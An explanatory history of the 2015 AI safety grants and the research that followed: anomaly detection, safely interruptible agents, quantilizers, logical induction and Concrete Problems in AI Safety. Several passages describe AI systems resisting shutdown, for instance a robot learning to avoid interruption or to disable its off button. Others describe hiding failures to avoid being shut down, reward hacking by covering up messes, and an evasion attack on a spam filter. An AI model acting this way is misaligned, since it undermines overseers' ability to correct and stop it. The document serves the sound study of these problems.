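### Dietterich's unknown unknowns

Dietterich wanted systems to behave safely when they encounter "unknown unknowns", which are features of the world that the systems' designers didn't model. Designers can't write rules for these, but a system may still be able to detect that an input is unlike anything it has seen, and then act cautiously or request help from a person.

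His project's paper on the Future of Life Institute list is *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (2016), by Siddiqui and colleagues. A rare pattern anomaly detector uses patterns, which are yes-or-no tests such as "the object is wider than three metres and moves sideways". A pattern is rare if at most a small fraction τ of normal inputs fit it. The detector raises an alarm when a new input fits a rare pattern.

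The detector has to estimate how rare each pattern is from a limited number of examples. If it checks many patterns, a few common ones may look rare by bad luck. A standard argument in statistics gives a number of examples that is always enough to prevent this. With H patterns, the measured frequencies will all be within ε/2 of the true ones, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples n satisfies

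n ≥ (2 / ε²) × ln(2H / δ)

The detector then raises an alarm for any input that fits a pattern with a measured frequency of at most τ + ε/2. This guarantees an alarm for every input that fits a truly rare pattern, and no alarm for an input whose patterns are all more common than τ + ε. Inputs in between may or may not trigger an alarm.

With a million patterns, ε at 1 percentage point and δ at 1%, the formula gives about 380,000 examples. Checking a thousand times as many patterns raises this only to about 520,000, because the number of patterns, H, is inside a logarithm. Reducing ε to 0.1 percentage points, however, takes 100 times as many examples. A designer can therefore look for many more kinds of strangeness with little extra data, but finding extremely rare ones takes far more.

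The guarantee covers rare patterns, whether or not they are dangerous, so a car may raise an alarm for a harmless carnival float and ignore a faulty brake light that looks normal. The detector also can't find a pattern in something it doesn't measure. Dietterich recognised this second problem in his proposal, which included the principle that systems should measure as many variables as possible, even ones that don't seem relevant to the task. Measuring more variables increases the number of possible patterns, which is one reason the slow growth of the logarithm matters.

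Dietterich planned to combine anomaly detection with conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Suppose a program has 99 labelled examples that it did not use in training, and gives each a score for how badly its label fits. For a new input, the program tries every label and keeps those whose scores rank among the lowest 95 of the 100. If the new input is of the same kind as the examples, the set will include the true label at least 95% of the time.

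This works with any underlying model, including a deep network, but the guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. Dietterich proposed basing the scores on anomaly detection, so that an animal of an unfamiliar species would fit every known label badly. The program might then keep no labels, a clear sign that it should ask a person.

For systems that act, Dietterich proposed ruling out unsafe actions first, then choosing the most useful of the rest. For example, a delivery robot might have a short route worth 10 points with an unfamiliar obstacle on it, and a familiar route worth 8. An ordinary planner would choose the short route unless someone had assigned a penalty to the obstacle, whereas Dietterich's would reject that route before comparing points. The rare-pattern argument is about counting and involves no neural network, so applying it to photographs would require useful patterns,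 perhaps ones that a network had learned.

### Rubinstein's attacks and Aiken's proofs

Rubinstein planned software that would find a system's weakest points before an attacker did. It would treat an attack as an optimisation problem in which the aim is to cause the largest error with a limited set of changes.

A spam filter might add up points for the words in a message and block any total above 3. Suppose a fraudulent message scores 4. The software would calculate which change lowers the score fastest, and might find that each added "meeting" takes off 0.8 points. Adding the word twice lowers the score to 2.4, and the message gets through. If the attacker can add only one word, the lowest possible score is 3.2, and the filter still blocks the message. The same approach applies to poisoning, where an attacker alters the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing.

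The software was to calculate the effect of each change by automatic differentiation, which works out slopes directly from a program's code. Deep networks learn by the same technique, so Rubinstein's approach should in principle apply to them too, although his proposal was about learning systems in general. The paper on the institute's list that comes closest to this work is one he co-wrote on the privacy of Bayesian inference. The only software release on the list is André Platzer's theorem prover. Even a good attack tool is more useful for proving that a system is vulnerable than for showing that it is safe, because failing to find an attack may only mean that the search was too limited.

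Aiken's project dealt with programs that calculate probabilities. Tests often miss mistakes in these programs because the wrong answers can still look reasonable. In the earlier example of the pump and its warning light, the correct chance of a fault was about 15%. A program that wrongly divided by 0.05, the chance of a false alarm, would give 18%, and few engineers would notice.

He planned to write computer-checkable proofs that four standard inference algorithms were correct. Each needed a different definition of "correct". The junction tree algorithm calculates exact probabilities, so its proof has to show that the answer is right. Gibbs sampling uses random draws and only approaches the right answer, so its proof has to show which distribution the draws converge to. All four algorithms were for probabilistic models whose structure a person specifies, and the plan did not include deep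 networks. The institute's early list of publications has no paper on verifying inference algorithms.

Such a proof would rule out the error that led to 18%, but it would not show that the model was accurate. If the warning light began to fail as it aged, the program would give a wrong answer even though it applied the laws of probability correctly.

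## Did the grants draw AI risk thinkers and machine learning researchers into joint work?

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute used their grants mainly for theory, policy research and meetings. Their researchers wrote few papers with people who built learning systems, but the meetings brought members of both groups together, sometimes for days.

Apart from the money for Katja Grace's forecasting, MIRI's funding was the $250,000 for Benja Fallenstein's project. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), this would pay for workshops and a few person-years of research over three years on open problems in MIRI's existing technical agenda. *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (Kumar, 2016) reports that the team compared its work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, long before anyone could send a rocket into space. But Tsiolkovsky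 could rely on known laws of motion, and nobody had comparable laws for intelligent machines.

### Logical induction

The project's most ambitious result was a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Simple computer programs, called traders, look for mistakes in the prices. Suppose "this number is prime" costs 40 cents and "this number is not prime" costs 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1 whether or not the number is prime. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader using a strategy that is quick to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

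Many other properties follow from this one requirement. If there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10% to a particular one being a 7. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is a probabilistic form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a machine that reasons only by proof.

A self-referential statement, such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents", could still have no stable price if traders bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees a stable price.

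The method closely resembles ensemble methods in machine learning, which combine the predictions of many models and give more weight to those that have done well. Garrabrant and colleagues cited a review of ensemble methods by Thomas Dietterich, another of the grant winners. The main difference is that the traders in their method don't have to predict anything. A trader can improve the prices just by noticing that two of them are inconsistent.

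The connection with deep learning practice is much weaker. The paper describes logical inductors as "not intended for practical use". They are extremely slow, they have no way to choose which questions to work on, and their guarantees apply only in the long run, with no way to calculate how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues did suggest an experiment that could have interested deep learning researchers. It would take a few simple traders and find approximate prices by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, but they had not tried it.

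### Limited optimisers

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a "quantilizer", an agent that optimises less hard. It starts with a set of actions that people have reason to trust, such as things human workers have done, and picks at random from the highest-scoring few percent, whereas an ordinary optimiser takes the action with the highest score.

Suppose a delivery company has records of 1,000 routes its drivers have taken across a city, and the fastest cuts through a square full of pedestrians. An optimiser that maximises only speed would choose this route every time, whereas a quantilizer that picks at random from the fastest 10% would choose it 1% of the time. Picking from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original collection, so rare actions stay fairly rare. Nobody has to identify the dangerous route in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares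 this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

This protection depends on which routes are in the heap. If 100 of the recorded routes crossed the square, they could fill the entire top 10%, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trustworthy collection would come from. Even a 1% chance of crossing the square on each delivery becomes a 63% chance of crossing it at least once in 100 deliveries. The company also loses some speed on nearly every delivery, because most of the routes in the top 10% are slower than the best safe one.

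Quantilizers are more relevant to learning systems than logical induction is, since reinforcement learning also pushes an agent to maximise a score that may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied the idea to agents whose observed reward can differ from their true reward, and its acknowledgements thank Taylor for her comments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), however, predicts that the benefits of quantilizers will not justify the significant loss of performance caused by restricting an agent's planning uniformly.

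### MIRI's machine learning agenda

In 2016 MIRI also published a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, with Taylor as first author. It covered problems that could arise if developers built very capable AI with methods similar to those used at the time. The agenda brought part of MIRI much closer to the machine learning researchers' subject. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of simple test environments for learning agents, cites the agenda.

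The grant probably did not pay for the agenda directly. It is not among the 43 publications that the Future of Life Institute lists for the program, and Fallenstein's proposal had promised toy models and formal foundations. However, the institute lists four informal articles that Taylor wrote in 2015, two of them about value learning. The grant may also have freed other money at MIRI for her work.

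The older, more theoretical agenda remained MIRI's main focus. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate, so it organised a review of five of MIRI's best results from 2015 and 2016, all from that agenda. It then gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research.

### Safely interruptible agents

The Future of Humanity Institute's centre grant paid mostly for work on policy. Bostrom wrote about the consequences of openness in AI development, and the centre held workshops on subjects such as international governance, surveillance and control of advanced AI. But the institute was also involved in the clearest case of joint research. Stuart Armstrong of the institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, who had both been in San Juan, wrote a paper about learning agents that people sometimes need to stop.

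*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay in, although its designers wanted it to go out. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off button.

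Their solution starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, and not as an event in its surroundings. The probability that the robot takes action a in state s is then

θI(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a | s)

π is the policy the robot has learned, and π_INT is the policy people impose during an interruption, such as "stop moving". I(s) is 1 if situation s calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. A robot is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 while π still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the robot again. This must be possible for any interruption rule and any imposed policy.

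θ can't simply be 1 from the start, because a robot that people always stopped at the door would never learn what was outside. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong proved sufficient is θ = 1 − c / log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c at 1, an interruption would still fail to take effect about 7% of the time after a million steps. That is a high failure rate for an emergency button, although the robot draws again at every step and so would rarely ignore a continuing signal for long.

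Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, already meets the definition if the robot keeps exploring. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is its new state, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. Suppose r is 0, γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2. The target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, even if a person then stops the robot, because the formula uses the best next action and not the one the robot actually takes. Interruptions therefore don't bias what it learns.

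Sarsa, another standard method, updates its estimate using the action the robot actually takes next. When a person stops the robot, the target drops from 9 to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and if this happens half the time, the average is 5.4. If the robot could instead do something worth 7 in a place where nobody interrupts it, a robot trained by Sarsa would learn to go there, while one trained by Q-learning would still prefer the option worth 9. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change, making Sarsa update its estimate using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

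They also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist being shut down.

But all these guarantees hold only in the long run, and a real robot may do serious damage before then. The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of states with a separate estimate for every state and action, so it doesn't cover deep networks. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, are not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. Scheduled interruptions are another open problem. A robot that knows it will be switched off at 2 am should first put down whatever it is carrying, but a safely interruptible robot acts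 as if no interruption were coming.

MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) relates the result to corrigibility. Armstrong and MIRI researchers had earlier tried to make agents indifferent to changes in their goals, and this paper made them indifferent to interference with their behaviour. This partially solved, for two textbook learning algorithms, a problem that the risk thinkers had raised. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), other researchers extended the definition to several agents that learn at the same time.

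It is doubtful that the grants led to this collaboration. The Future of Life Institute lists the paper as a product of the program, but the acknowledgements don't mention the institute. In them, Orseau and Armstrong thank Alexander Tamas and people at the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and DeepMind. Armstrong's fellowship was named after Tamas, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of the work. Orseau had also worked on the subject before, co-writing a 2011 paper on how agents could defeat any reward function by finding shortcuts. Meeting in San Juan may have helped the two men work together, but they might well have done so anyway.

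### The 2016 meetings

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day colloquium series in Berkeley in May and June 2016. Over 50 people from 25 institutions came, including Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, Francesca Rossi and Dietterich. The series included four workshops, and the Future of Life Institute published the names of the workshop participants.

| Workshop | Participants | From MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or CSER | From Google or the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms |
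|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Robustness and error-tolerance | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Preference specification | 19 | 7 | 1 |
| Agent models and multi-agent dilemmas | 17 | 5 | 1 |

Many people attended more than one workshop, and the lists contain 37 different names. Six of these people worked at Google or the Montreal laboratory, a leading centre for deep learning. One of the six, János Kramár, was already involved before the workshops, as he had been a local organiser in San Juan and had contributed to the priorities document. Most of the others on the lists came from universities or had no affiliation with a large AI laboratory.

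The workshops covered topics from both fields. The description of the robustness workshop begins with distribution shift, which statisticians already worked on. It then turns to a problem risk thinkers already worked on, that a system capable of planning may have a reason to hide failures that would get it shut down. At the transparency workshop, Dietterich gave an overview of how difficult it is to understand what AI systems are doing internally. The workshop on agent models discussed how a system can change its own data, as a widely used spam filter does by giving spammers a reason to write different messages.

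MIRI's other workshops were less mixed. At an August 2016 workshop on logic, probability and reflection, seven of the nine participants worked at MIRI and the other two were from Berkeley.

The workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" took place on 23 June 2016 in New York, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Taylor and Andrew Critch of MIRI organised it with Dietterich, Percy Liang, Jacob Steinhardt and Adrian Weller. So AI risk thinkers were now helping to run an event at a machine learning conference, where they could meet researchers who would not have gone to a MIRI colloquium in Berkeley.

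The participants discussed how to estimate cause and effect from medical records, how to protect classifiers from attackers, and how to train agents to avoid risk when their model of the world may be wrong. They also discussed guarantees about behaviour over time, such as that a robot will always return to its charger before its battery runs out. One recommendation was to appoint a "red team" to corrupt the data deliberately. Researchers could work on these problems without believing in superintelligence. Someone, apparently one of the organisers, wrote on the Future of Life Institute's page that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions. Organisers tend to judge their own workshops favourably, but Open Philanthropy also thought this one had helped to build the field. It disclosed that Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers.

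### Papers with authors from both groups

Only one of the program's 43 listed publications, the paper by Orseau and Armstrong, is clearly joint work, if that means a paper with one author from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or CSER and another who worked on learning systems elsewhere.

A more generous count gives four. It includes the two papers on inferring preferences that Owain Evans, by then at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who worked on computer models of human reasoning. Jan Leike, a reinforcement learning theorist, wrote the fourth, on learning agents that play games against each other, with Taylor and Fallenstein. Leike is a borderline case because he had joined the Future of Humanity Institute by June 2016. The institute's list names only the first author for 25 of the publications, so a count based on affiliations could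 be off by a paper or two.

Six other publications on the list came from the risk institutes: Bostrom's report on openness and five papers by MIRI researchers, including *Logical Induction*. So most of what the risk thinkers wrote was still theory or policy produced among themselves. But co-authorship is a narrow test. Russell's team at Berkeley wrote about value alignment and off switches without a co-author from MIRI or Oxford, and that work was arguably a more important link between the groups than any joint paper.

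### How much would have happened anyway?

In 2015 Open Philanthropy was "very pleased" with the quality of the applications and the panel's decisions. In April 2017, a year and a half into the projects, its assessment was more mixed.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the program |
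| 8 | From people or groups in effective altruism who were somewhat likely to do similar work anyway |
| 6 | Policy and strategy projects, at least some of which might have happened anyway |
| 2 | Training programs for students, likely to be valuable |

Many risk thinkers belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The categories add up to 29, so at least eight of the 37 projects have no verdict. Open Philanthropy separately reviewed the first-year reports of the eight or so projects that had been below the bar for funding before it contributed. Six seemed to have gone fairly well, while two had made less progress than expected.

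Open Philanthropy had relatively low confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth. It also had a stake in the program, having paid for part of it and supplied a reviewer, Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, whose opinion was the basis for the first two categories, had helped run the competition. Open Philanthropy mostly did not name the projects it judged, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so outsiders can't compare its judgements with the papers.

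One of Open Philanthropy's worries by 2017 was relabelled research, and some of the program's publications show how hard it is to tell this from real work on open problems in control or reliability. Brian Ziebart's project continued his earlier work on distribution shift, but that work already addressed a real safety problem, and extending it was a reasonable use of a grant. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a technical report from 2013, is on the program's list of publications even though it predates the San Juan conference by more than a year. The list is therefore not a reliable record of what the grants funded.

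It is also uncertain how much of the risk thinkers' grant-funded work would have happened without the grants. MIRI would probably have done similar work anyway, including its work on logical induction. Its grant for research and workshops came to about $83,000 a year. It had already planned in 2014 to expand its research team, and in 2015 it had its most successful fundraiser up to then. However, MIRI partly attributed the growing interest in AI safety to the San Juan conference, so the conference may have helped it raise money from other donors.

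Grace's project, AI Impacts, probably depended more on its grant. When she announced it in July 2015, along with a smaller grant from the Future of Humanity Institute, she wrote that AI Impacts was "no longer in urgent need of support".

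## What later organisations, papers and funding followed?

The 2015 events led directly to two more conferences and a second round of grants. One of the first grants supported part of the work for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an influential paper on accidents in machine learning. There is much less evidence that the events led to OpenAI, although two of its founders attended the San Juan conference.

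The table grades the main claims. "Documented" means a participant, a funder or the work confirms the link. "Plausible" means the same people or ideas appear in both places, but the evidence for a connection is circumstantial.

| Later event | Link to the 2015 events | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation invites research on self-assessing systems, August 2015 | An official contacted Russell partly because of the open letter | Documented |
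| OpenAI, December 2015 | Musk and Sutskever had both been in San Juan | Plausible for Sutskever's recruitment, otherwise only later in time |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, June 2016 | A grant supported one of the six authors | Documented |
| Russell's centre at Berkeley, August 2016 | It continued the research in his grant proposal | Documented for the research, plausible for the founding |
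| DARPA's program on explainable AI, 2016 | None known | Only later in time |
| Conferences in 2017 and 2019 | The same institute organised them as successors | Documented |
| Second round of grants, 2018 | The money came from Musk's 2015 pledge | Documented |

Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended the San Juan conference, wrote a year later that the conference seemed to have led many high-profile people to take AI safety more seriously. The organisation did not name these people or describe what they did next, so its account only weakly supports any particular claim in the table.

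### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit AI laboratory. Its founders included Musk and Sam Altman, who was running a start-up incubator at the time. Altman is not on the published list of San Juan participants.

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

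Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI would not exist if Google co-founder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who cares more about humans than about digital forms of life (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) dates this insult to a party in July 2015. If that date is right, the insult came about two months after Altman's email, so it can't have started Musk's discussion with Altman, though it may still have persuaded Musk to commit himself.

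Metz and colleagues give two other reasons. Musk was angry about losing DeepMind, in which he had invested before Google bought it, and a few weeks after the party he had dinner with Altman and several researchers. Their explanation does not include the San Juan conference. They also report that in about 2012 Hassabis warned Musk that colonising Mars would not save humanity if superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk was therefore worried about AI long before he went to Puerto Rico.

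The trial evidence also points to Google. Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook, according to pre-trial evidence described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). However, the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises to Musk, so lawyers had little reason to ask about the Puerto Rico conference.

The San Juan conference may have mattered more for recruitment. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk persuaded Sutskever to become OpenAI's chief scientist instead of staying at Google. The conference gave the two men a chance to talk about AI safety eleven months before OpenAI's launch, which could have made Sutskever easier to recruit, but the guest list is the only evidence for this.

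### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, three of whom had a connection to the grants program. Christiano and Steinhardt had been in San Juan and won grants, and Dario Amodei had reviewed applications. The paper acknowledges that a grant from the program supported Christiano. It is probably the best-known work that the program helped to fund, but the Future of Life Institute's list of publications omits it.

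They also thanked 29 people for feedback or discussions, seven of whom are on the San Juan participant list. The seven include Sutskever, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau, who built or studied learning systems, and Daniel Dewey, who came from the Future of Humanity Institute. They also thanked Jessica Taylor of MIRI, who had not been in San Juan.

The paper describes five problems using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Each is related to a problem in the priorities document or the 2015 grant proposals.

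| Problem | What the robot might do | Related work from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | Russell's warning about objectives that leave something out |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that it can't see it | The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt and collects it again |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone because it can't ask about every object | Christiano's plan to consult people only about uncertain decisions |
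| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Dietterich's plan to rule out unsafe actions first |
| Distribution shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | The grants to Liang, Dietterich and Ziebart |

The priorities document seems to have had little direct influence on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei and colleagues cited it under "related efforts" and described its discussion of accidents as briefer than theirs. They said informal writing by Christiano and another co-author had inspired parts of the paper.

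The main innovation of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was to treat safety as a set of experiments on current machine learning systems. The paper argued that researchers "need not invoke these extreme scenarios", meaning superintelligent agents, to discuss accidents usefully. It noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not focused much on modern machine learning, and described MIRI's treatment of some of the same problems as more philosophical. It still cited both institutes' research, along with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and several other results from the grants.

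For example, they worked through ways to stop a robot from causing side effects. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box and loses 4 for every object that ends up somewhere new. The penalty gives it a reason to walk around the vase. But if the program compares the room with how it looked at the start, the robot also loses 4 points when a colleague moves a chair, so it has a reason to stop her.

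It is better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, because the colleague would have moved the chair anyway. But standing still is not always harmless, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a system could instead learn the penalty from many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

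They also considered penalising a robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is the amount of information an agent's actions could transmit to its future environment. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not, so the penalty would hardly discourage the robot from standing next to it. The penalty could even give the robot a reason to break a vase now, because that would remove the option of breaking it later.

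For distribution shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a speech recognition system on standard recordings and then testing it on noisy or accented speech. The system should be well calibrated, so that when it reports 70% confidence in a word, it is right about 70% of the time. It could transcribe the new speech poorly as long as its confidence scores reflected that. A deep learning researcher could have started this experiment immediately. The paper cites at least 20 works on neural networks, while the January 2015 version of the priorities document cited none about deep learning.

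"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably have existed without the grants program. Christiano's grant was only $50,000, and four of the paper's six authors worked at Google or OpenAI. Open Philanthropy thought its involvement in the grants might have increased Amodei's engagement with AI safety, but was not confident of this.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the list of five problems as "commonly cited" and compares three of them with real cases, focusing on aspects of the cases that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

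### Russell's centre at Berkeley

The University of California, Berkeley, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016, with Russell as its head. Open Philanthropy gave the centre about $5.5 million, roughly 16 times as much as Russell's 2015 grant. The Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, also supported its research.

Russell's grant and the centre both supported his team's work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether the grant helped to create the centre. Russell had worked out his approach before San Juan and was prominent enough to attract money without the institute's help. However, Open Philanthropy, the centre's main funder, had a good opportunity to judge his work in 2015, because it had watched him present his ideas at the conference and had access to his proposal during the review.

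### US government funders

On 28 August 2015 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals on systems that can monitor and assess themselves. According to its *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015), robust systems have to "recognize their own limits" and predict their own breakdowns, including when they meet new situations or an adversary manipulates their inputs. For example, a translation program could warn its user that a sentence is too unusual to translate reliably. The topics included measuring uncertainty, self-diagnosis, self-repair and changing a system's behaviour after something goes wrong.

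According to Open Philanthropy's 2017 review, Russell had argued for language similar to that in the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals. Open Philanthropy believed that Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF program director, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Munoz-Avila is one of two contacts listed in the NSF letter, which fits this account. Open Philanthropy was not sure whether the grants program itself had contributed, and the reason given in the NSF letter for the invitation is growing interest among researchers.

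This is good evidence that the open letter influenced a public funder, but the effect on spending may have been small. The NSF offered no extra money and created no new program, so applicants had to compete with everyone else for the ordinary budget of its Robust Intelligence program. They mainly gained assurance that these topics were eligible.

The link to DARPA, the military research agency, is much weaker. In 2016 the agency announced a program on explainable AI, which aimed to make the decisions of machine learning systems understandable to their users. Open Philanthropy believed the program might be related to the publicity around the 2015 grants, but it had no specific information about a causal connection. The military had its own reasons to want explanations, since an analyst who receives a warning from a machine needs to know whether to trust it.

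In 2017 Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have more influence on the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA than it had expected. It later became a partner in a 2023 NSF program, described in the agency's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, for research on making learning systems robust to extreme events and monitoring them for unsafe behaviour. The experience of 2015 may have encouraged this partnership, but by 2023 there were many newer reasons to worry about AI.

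### The conferences in 2017 and 2019

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 for general support, partly because the San Juan conference had impressed Open Philanthropy's staff. The institute planned to spend at least $150,000 on another AI conference that year, but the conference took place in January 2017 at Asilomar in California.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) described this meeting as a sequel to San Juan. The meeting's main product was the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles for making AI beneficial. Over 1,500 people had signed them by the end of the month. The California legislature later endorsed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

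In January 2019 the institute returned to Puerto Rico for a conference called "Beneficial AGI 2019". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can. The 2015 open letter had not mentioned human-level AI.

### The rest of Musk's pledge

The 2018 grants also focused on AGI. The institute received applications from 181 teams requesting $47 million and funded ten projects for almost exactly $2 million. About 5.5% of applicants succeeded, compared with roughly 12% in 2015.

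| Investigator | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | How governments and companies could govern advanced AI | $276,000 |
| Hutter | Mathematical theory of controlling a superintelligent agent | $276,000 |
| Sadigh | Learning the preferences of different kinds of people | $250,000 |
| Evans | Breaking hard questions into small tasks | $225,000 |
| Han | Incentives to follow safety agreements in an AI race | $224,747 |
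| Hernandez-Orallo | What makes intelligence general, and the risks | $220,000 |
| Stone | Teaching robots moral behaviour through human feedback | $200,000 |
| Tenenbaum | How people cooperate with unfamiliar partners | $150,000 |
| Ermon | Learning the goals of several agents at once | $100,000 |
| Miller | Guide to utility functions for AGI theorists | $78,289 |

No abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* mentions deep learning or neural networks. Some teams may have used them anyway, since several planned to use machine learning. Three projects, led by Dorsa Sadigh, Peter Stone and Stefano Ermon, were mainly about systems that learn from people and received 27.5% of the money. That is close to the 29% that went to learning systems in 2015 under the strict count. Including Owain Evans's project would raise the 2018 share to 39%.

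The absence of deep learning is more surprising in 2018 than in 2015, because the method had become far more important. One likely reason is that the call was again for researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already shown that researchers at companies could work on safety without an outside grant. The institute's narrower focus on AGI may also have favoured theory and policy over experiments with existing networks.

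Evans's project continued Christiano's idea of a chain of AI systems, which by 2018 had become a method called iterated distillation and amplification. In each round, a person answers questions with help from copies of the current system, and developers train the next system to imitate those answers. The person and the copies together should always be more capable than the system being trained, so that they can keep overseeing it.

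This works only if people can divide hard problems into small, mostly independent tasks. Evans planned to test that by using people in place of the AI. For example, several people could each check one step of a long argument without seeing the rest. If they regularly missed errors that a single careful reader would find, an AI system built the same way might miss them too.

Together, the two rounds used $7.5 million to $8 million of Musk's pledge, depending on whether he paid the planned $6 million for the first round or only his share of the published awards. Conn does not account for the remaining $2 million to $2.5 million.

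### How people from 2015 describe that period now

Several people involved in the 2015 events have since led AI laboratories. Hassabis still runs DeepMind, and Musk later started xAI. Amodei joined OpenAI, objected to its commercial direction, and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. Metz and colleagues observed that some of the people most worried about AI are also among the most determined to build it.

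In the 2026 trial, Musk told the court that he and Altman had agreed in 2015 to keep AI out of the hands of people who wanted to profit from it. He said this was the only way to stop AI from "killing us all", although he later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. He had an interest in giving this account because it supported his claim that Altman had betrayed OpenAI's original purpose. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Its verdict does not settle what the founders believed about safety in 2015.

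Russell also testified, warning that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). In San Juan he had concentrated on machines with the wrong objectives, a problem researchers could work on by themselves. Competition between companies is a different kind of problem, because a laboratory that takes more time over safety may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

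The 2015 letter asked for research and did not request any regulation, but the Future of Life Institute has since also demanded limits on AI. In 2023 it published an open letter, signed by Musk and Russell, calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In February 2026 Tegmark argued in a statement published by the institute that safety should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and urged lawmakers to put limits into law.
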